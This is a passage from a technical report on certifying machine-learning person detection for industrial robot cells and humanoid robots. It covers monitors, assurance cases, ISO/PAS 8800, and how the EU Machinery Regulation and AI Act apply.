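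4. The Bayesian network combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensor data. It assigns a probability to each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".
5. In the last state, the vehicle falls back to simpler cruise control.

Without SafeML, a misread sign could leave "fully safe" as the most probable state, at 42%, even though the vehicle was exceeding the real speed limit. With a SafeML flag, the most probable state was "critical ML failure", at 54% in most cases, even when speed and distance looked normal. The design therefore changes the risk assessment while the vehicle is moving, which a plain fault tree can't do.

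The evidence for the monitor itself is limited. Arshadizadeh and colleagues tabulate ten cases with SafeML, which flagged eight. Two of those eight were false alarms, because the signs had been read correctly. The text describes the two unflagged cases as errors that SafeML missed, but the table lists both signs as read correctly. If the table is right, SafeML caught all six errors, but six cases are only enough to show a detection rate of at least 61% at 95% confidence. The paper gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate.

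The flagging rule is also ambiguous. The formula raises a flag if one colour deviates, but part of the explanation requires all three to deviate, which would produce fewer alarms and more misses. The state probabilities can't serve as failure rates. The network assigns 13% to "high risk" even when the sign is read correctly and the speed is legal, and the paper reports no comparison with observed frequencies.

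In the robot cell, comparing colour values could detect a failed lamp or a dirty lens, but it would probably miss a worker in grey overalls kneeling in front of a grey fixture.

### Two ways to use the learned chain

The designer can avoid most of these demands by giving the learned chain a smaller role. A conventional safety function can enforce the separation distance with a rated sensor and the fixed approach speed, while the learned chain only plans the arm's movements so that this function has to intervene less often. If the learned chain is itself the safety function, its forecast determines how close the arm may come, and nothing else stops the arm to protect people.

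| | Learned chain as safety function | Conventional function with learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a missed worker | The arm may hit the worker | The conventional function stops the arm |
| What the designer must prove | Error rate, second channel, monitor's detection rate, development process for the models | Rating of the conventional function, and that the planner can't override or disable it |
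| Effect of retraining | The safety evidence has to be renewed | None on the safety function |
| Productivity given up | Stops caused by the monitor | Speed whenever the worker is near |

The conventional design limits productivity because the arm may approach a worker 0.8 metres away at no more than 0.36 metres per second, even if the forecast is perfect. The planner can still improve productivity, for instance by sending the arm to the tray when the worker is elsewhere. In the risk assessment, the designer shouldn't count on the planner to make dangerous situations rarer, because that would give it a safety role.

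In the control-barrier experiments of Parma and colleagues, the controller uses a person's position, speed and acceleration to predict the smallest distance between the person and the robot arm during a full stop. The barrier function h is this distance minus a limit of 0.25 metres. To keep h from falling below zero, the controller lets it shrink no faster than 9.65 × h metres per second. When the predicted distance is ten centimetres above the limit, it may shrink at up to 0.97 metres per second, and at one centimetre above the limit, the maximum rate is a tenth of that.

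| Controller, 15,000 simulated seconds | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed, share of nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limit, fixed path | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9% | – |
| Barrier, limited deviation from the path | 789 | 92.9% | 81% |

The version with limited deviation is the most useful for production. It completed 19 times as many laps as the conventional limit and missed only one waypoint in 14, but an assembly robot would still need a way to repeat the steps it missed.

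Parma and colleagues conclude that the approach mathematically guarantees safety, but the guarantee assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop and that the measurements are right. In their test with a real arm, the measurements came from a camera system that locates 18 points on the body, so a designer who relied on the barrier alone would make a learned chain the safety function. Acceleration is especially sensitive to errors in the measured positions. At 25 images a second and without smoothing, errors of one centimetre in three successive positions can distort the calculated acceleration by up to 25 metres per second squared.

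In the real test, h was also negative at times while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had approached too fast for the arm to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest raising the limit above 0.25 metres to deal with this, which would lose some of the productivity.

The barrier controller was not tested inside a conventional limit, which is the arrangement the second design calls for. The output of that arrangement would lie between the extremes in the table, because the controller could still steer around the person but could not use high speed close to them. For a cell that needs PL d now, the conventional function is the one a designer can defend. A trial of the combination would show how much output is lost.

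A middle course is to use a conventional function to limit the arm's speed and force so that contact causes only reversible injury. The risk graph can then give PL b instead of PL d for the learned chain. This raises the maximum allowed rate of dangerous failures tenfold, to 10⁻⁵ per hour, and reduces the number of failure-free approaches needed in the test to three million.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

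Every measure so far relies on stopping the arm when there is doubt. This works for a fixed arm because cutting the power closes its brakes, which hold it in place without a computer. A walking humanoid robot, however, falls over when its power is cut.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, the Siemens feasibility study, describes a "fail-passive gap" that arises because a humanoid's safe state is standing still in balance. Holding that state takes power, working sensors and a running control program for as long as someone is nearby. In the study's 3 by 1.5 metre cell, a Unitree G1 robot carried a small cube between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety controller sent the stop command by radio. The study's reference emergency stop used two contactors to cut the power, but the humanoid's own balancing software had to carry out its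 stop, on a computer without a safety rating.

The team interrupted the communication in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This shows that the arrangement can work, but 12 successes are compatible with a fall in up to 22% of stops. The team left the stopping distance and the rate of unnecessary stops to a later study.

The worst-case stopping time is also longer than the paper's total of about 1.1 seconds, which includes up to 1.0 second for the robot itself to stop. The paper counts 39 milliseconds for the radio link, but the link's watchdog allows up to 192. Using the watchdog's limit raises the total to 1.27 seconds, and a walking person covers about a quarter of a metre more before the robot stops.

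Braking harder doesn't necessarily help, because an abrupt stop can topple the robot. If a stop command comes while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first. The separation distance must therefore be large enough for a stop command that comes at the worst moment in the walking cycle.

Researchers are now training networks to help humanoid robots stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether the robot can still reach a stable stand. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a learned stopping movement and, when standing is no longer possible, a damped fall. In simulation, the robot stopped successfully in 96.4% of 179,650 starts. The starting movements were deliberately unlike the training data, so the remaining 3.6% is not a failure rate for ordinary work. It is still far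 from anything a performance level would allow. The learned stop would also need its own evidence, in addition to the evidence for the chain that detects people.

Until such evidence exists, the Siemens team recommends limiting the walking speed and the number of stop commands, and protecting people physically from a fall. False alarms add to the number of stop commands. When a detector mistakes a coat for a person, a fixed arm loses a few seconds, but a humanoid has to stop again and could fall.

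## Having the system assessed and certified

An assessor needs more than a PFH below the PL d ceiling to confirm PL d for the example cell. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the usual steps of a functional safety assessment, from hazard analysis through requirements, design and testing to maintenance and the documentation of every change.

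For a cell with a learned chain, the assessor needs seven things besides the rate:

- The safety requirements state when the arm must stop, how fast and at which performance level, and what each model has to contribute.
- The data specification lists the postures, clothing, lighting and numbers of people that the recordings must show. The National Academies point out that data define what a learned component should do, and that this definition is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input.
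- Training records link the installed network to its images, labels, settings and software versions. If the detector misses a kneeling worker, the developers can then find out whether such images were missing or wrongly labelled.
- Evidence against systematic faults includes reviews and tests of the conventional software, and a search for conditions that trigger errors in the models.
- The hardware documents give the category, the diagnostic coverage and the measures against common-cause failures.
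- Validation results come from the complete cell, with real people and with recordings that the developers have not used for training.
- The change procedure states who may alter the models, cameras or layout, and which tests must follow.

### A short assurance case

An assurance case connects these documents. It starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The National Academies cite UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, as a good example of the method because it requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim.

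For the example cell, the top claim could be that, within the operating domain, the arm fails to stop for a worker less than once in a million hours. This excerpt shows four of the claims that would have to support it, with invented evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The data specification covers every posture that workers adopt at the tray | Three weeks of observation at the tray | A rare posture may not have occurred in that time |
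| The installed detector is the one the testers examined | The cell compares the network file with the test report at every start | Little |
| The detector misses a worker in at most one of 33 million approaches | 10,000 approaches without a miss | The test supports only one in 3,300 |
| A frozen camera image leads to a stop | Testers froze each camera 50 times, and the arm stopped every time | Images that freeze only in part |

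The third claim fails because the evidence falls short by a factor of 10,000. The other three claims can't make up for this failure, since a missed worker is enough to defeat the top claim. The designer has to collect more evidence or give the learned chain a smaller role.

A weakness of the method is that the people who write the case also choose its claims. A team that never thought of kneeling workers could write a convincing case that doesn't mention them. Assessors should therefore look for missing claims as carefully as they check those the case makes. This excerpt, for example, has no claim about forecasts that arrive too late.

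### The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle applied to a robot cell

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, includes a lifecycle for developing learned components. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, applied this lifecycle to a robot arm in a production hall (*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, 2026). The arm must stop for people but keep working when driverless transport vehicles pass.

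The lifecycle has five activities, which developers repeat until the evidence supports a safety argument:

1. **Requirements.** A risk assessment under ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1 led to the requirement that a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. The team assigned part of this to the learned detector, as a "sufficiently low" rate of missed people. They set that rate at PL b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.
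2. **Data.** The team described the operating domain under three headings: environment, scenery and moving objects. Three ceiling cameras recorded colour and depth from different angles, so that one could see a person hidden from another. The team kept adding recordings of situations in which detectors struggled.
3. **Architecture.** A learned detector looks for people and vehicles. A conventional motion-detection program runs beside it as a fallback.
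4. **Evaluation.** The test set had 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people. The detector missed 1,897 of them, or 25%.
5. **Mitigation.** The team sorted the dangerous misses into three groups: partly hidden people, unusual poses and unexpected clothing, such as a fire-protection suit.

The miss rate of 25% comes from a deliberately difficult test set, so it doesn't estimate how often the detector would miss people in ordinary production. Kurzidem and colleagues nevertheless use it to calculate how many frames in a row the software would have to combine to meet PL b:

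0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵, so n ≥ 9

This compares the probability of missing a person in n successive frames, on the left, with a rate per hour, on the right. If the frames are independent, nine misses in a row have a probability of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. At the example cell's ten approaches an hour, with only one such run of frames per approach, that gives 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, four times the PL b ceiling. Eleven frames would be enough to get below it. Combining frames also increases the separation distance. At 25 images a second, a detection that comes only in the ninth frame is 0.32 seconds late, which adds 0.83 metres.

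The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Kurzidem and colleagues state it and say that it amounts to having no systematic errors. But their own examples include a person bending down to tie a shoe and a person behind a large box, and each scene changes little over nine frames. The calculation therefore doesn't show that the detector meets PL b, and the list of situations in which the detector fails is the more useful result.

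The fallback addresses some of these situations because a person in an odd pose usually still moves, but both programs could miss a worker who kneels without moving. Motion detection alone can't distinguish a worker from a transport vehicle. If the software relies on the learned detector to decide which movements to ignore, the detector's errors can disable the fallback. The team left implementing and evaluating its remedies to the next round of development, so there are no measurements of how many misses they prevent.

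An assessor should also question the operating domain's limit of 2 metres per second squared on human acceleration. A hand that starts from rest, travels half a metre in half a second and stops again needs a peak acceleration of at least 8 metres per second squared, so ordinary quick reaches into the tray would fall outside the stated domain.

Kurzidem and colleagues recommend refining the specification and the model's requirements in each round, and renegotiating a safety requirement if no remedy can meet it. Renegotiation is reasonable if it changes how the system is used, for example by slowing the arm until contact causes only minor injury. It would be dangerous to relax the target just to match what the detector had achieved. They also found that people still have to do much of the work by hand, such as looking through frames for patterns in the misses.

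### What a road-vehicle document can supply

According to Kurzidem and colleagues, the machinery standards mostly apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software and give little guidance on suitable models, metrics or remedies. ISO/PAS 8800 helps fill this gap by setting out an order of work and listing methods.

The Fraunhofer team took its reliability target for the robot cell's stop function from ISO 13849-1 and its speeds for the human body from ISO/TS 15066. It had to write its own description of the operating domain, because standard descriptions exist for automated driving but not for factories.

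When a manufacturer applies a harmonised standard, European authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A machine builder does not get this presumption by following a road-vehicle document such as ISO/PAS 8800. The builder can cite the document as evidence of careful development, but the assessor decides how much that evidence is worth. TS 22440, the planned specification for AI in safety functions, is still unfinished.

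### The Machinery Regulation and models frozen after training

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Part A of its Annex I lists products that a manufacturer may not assess alone. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, two of the six categories concern machine learning:

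- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions
- machinery with such systems built in, if nobody has sold the systems separately (the obligation then covers only those systems)

A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, has to assess these products. EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's agency for safety at work, lists the annexes that set out the procedures. The procedures include type-examination, which suits a sensor built in series, and unit verification, which suits a single robot cell.

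The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". On the narrow reading, the term covers only models that keep learning in operation, so it excludes the example cell's detector, which stops learning once it is installed. The wording supports this reading, because "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning" if every trained network qualified. So does the fact that a frozen detector keeps giving the same output for the same image.

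The broad reading of the law covers any system whose behaviour evolved during training. Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) defends this reading on the grounds that learned behaviour is hard to predict whether or not the learning continues. Intertek cites no official text, and as a testing company it would gain business from a wider obligation. A better argument for the broad reading is that TR 5469 allows safety functions to learn only during development, so a law covering only models that keep learning would apply almost exclusively to systems that a functional-safety assessor should reject anyway.

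Official guidance has not settled the question. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation with national authorities and industry. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. By 11 November, the Commission's expert group had endorsed four chapters on other subjects, but the drafters had not yet agreed on the AI chapter, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from IBF Solutions, a software company for machine builders. The finished guide will not be binding. The Commission said in its *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) that binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice.

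The dispute matters less for a supplier who sells a person detector as a separate safety device. Part B of Annex I covers protective devices that detect people. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, explains that manufacturers may assess Part B products without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational safety body, notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the regulation yet. The supplier would therefore need a notified body on either reading.

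Under the narrow reading, a machine builder who develops a detector for its own cell may assess the detector without a notified body, but under the broad reading, selling the cell without a notified body's assessment would break the law. Until the guide or a court settles the question, the cautious course is to assume that frozen models are included, because an unnecessary assessment wastes only time and money.

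According to the April minutes, certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the product must also meet any new requirements that apply to it. For AI, this can mean getting a supplementary certificate from a notified body.

### How the AI Act applies to machinery

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law requires third-party assessment of the product. The second condition also covers products whose manufacturers may avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards.

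The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives an example of a safety component that matches the robot cell almost exactly: a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. The draft counts missed detections, late outputs and gradual loss of performance as malfunctions. It doesn't specify whether a frozen model counts as self-evolving.

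Such a system would originally have had to meet the technical requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, ended this overlap by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* require the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The new requirements will cover risk management, data, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

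The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without these additions for up to 18 months after January 2027. Its general health and safety requirements and the duty to involve a notified body will still apply during that time. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show conformity.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because AI increasingly performs functions that mechanical safeguards once did. The new law requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but EUROGIP points out that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. In a memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the British government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk conditions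 at present, so few products may be affected at first.

The new law also affects the choice between using the learned chain as the safety function and using it only as a planner. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A planner that only improves the arm's productivity has no such function, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. The Commission's draft gives the example of software that makes a gas appliance more efficient but could cause carbon monoxide to form if it failed. The cell's designer should therefore document that the conventional function stops the arm whatever the planner does.

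### Certified products

In April 2025, the Czech company Invanta announced a certificate for NeuraSafe, a learned camera sensor that detects people near machines such as presses and robots and can stop the machine. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) gives the rating as SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, and describes the sensor as the first of its kind. SIL 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, ten times the limit for PL d. The company said it was working on higher levels.

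The announcement shows that a certifier has accepted a product of this kind, but it doesn't name the certifier or give a miss rate or an operating domain. A buyer should ask for the certificate and the safety manual, and check whether the rating covers the network's ability to find people. If it does, the buyer also needs to know which postures, clothing and lighting the tests included.

SICK's safeVisionary2 has a higher rating but contains no learned person detector. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports that it is certified to PL c. A time-of-flight camera measures how long light takes to travel to a surface and back, so it can monitor a three-dimensional zone without recognising what enters it. It would respond the same way to a kneeling worker in grey overalls and a box of the same size. The certificate is therefore no evidence that a neural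 network can reach PL c, which is itself one level below what the example cell needs.

Some certificates give neither a SIL nor a PL, and a designer can't convert them into either. For example, LUIS, a maker of camera systems for vehicles, advertises a camera with learned perception that is certified to GS-Bau-70, a German test specification.

As of early December 2026, no supplier appears to have announced a SIL 2 or PL d certificate for learned person detection. One may have gone unnoticed, so a designer should ask suppliers directly. Fraunhofer IKS is also developing a camera-based detector with a sister institute in the *PROTECT* project, but it is a prototype.

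### Retrained models and new sites

An assessment applies to a particular version of the system in a particular use. When either changes, the designer has to work out which evidence still holds. For the example cell, the main cases are:

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Risk assessment, hardware ratings, verification of the stop check | Detection tests, calibration of the prediction sets, monitor thresholds |
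| Same system at a second factory | Hardware ratings, training records | Risk assessment, separation distance, operating domain, tests with the new workers and surroundings |
| New work clothes | Risk assessment, hardware ratings | Data specification, detection tests in the new clothes |
| Camera in a new position | Risk assessment, training records | Alignment, blind spots, detection tests from the new angle |

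The prediction sets need a new calibration even if nobody changes the predictor, because their size also depends on the detector's position errors.

Moving the system to a second factory can change its error rate even if the software is unchanged. The National Academies describe how a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital can perform worse at a hospital with a different mix of patients, because cases that were rare in training are common there. Similarly, a detector trained on few examples of kneeling workers could fail often at a station where people kneel all day.

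An acceptance test of about 300 approaches can reveal a large drop in performance at the new site, but it is far too small to confirm the original rate. The designer therefore also has to show that the new site lies within the operating domain of the original tests.

The National Academies argue that a system encountering new kinds of objects needs continual retraining, which conflicts with the need to test each version again. Developers can retest less often by collecting errors and releasing a few larger updates. They can also run the new detector alongside the old one for several weeks without letting the new one control the arm. This shows where the two detectors disagree, but it doesn't reveal workers that both miss.

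For a certified product, the manufacturer should agree with the notified body in advance which changes need a new examination.

A factory that retrains the detector itself may also take on legal duties. The Machinery Regulation defines "substantial modification" for the first time, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. The Commission's guide is supposed to explain when an update becomes a substantial modification, but its drafters reported slow progress on this in April 2026. Until they finish, the purchase contract should state who may retrain the detector and who pays for the new assessment.
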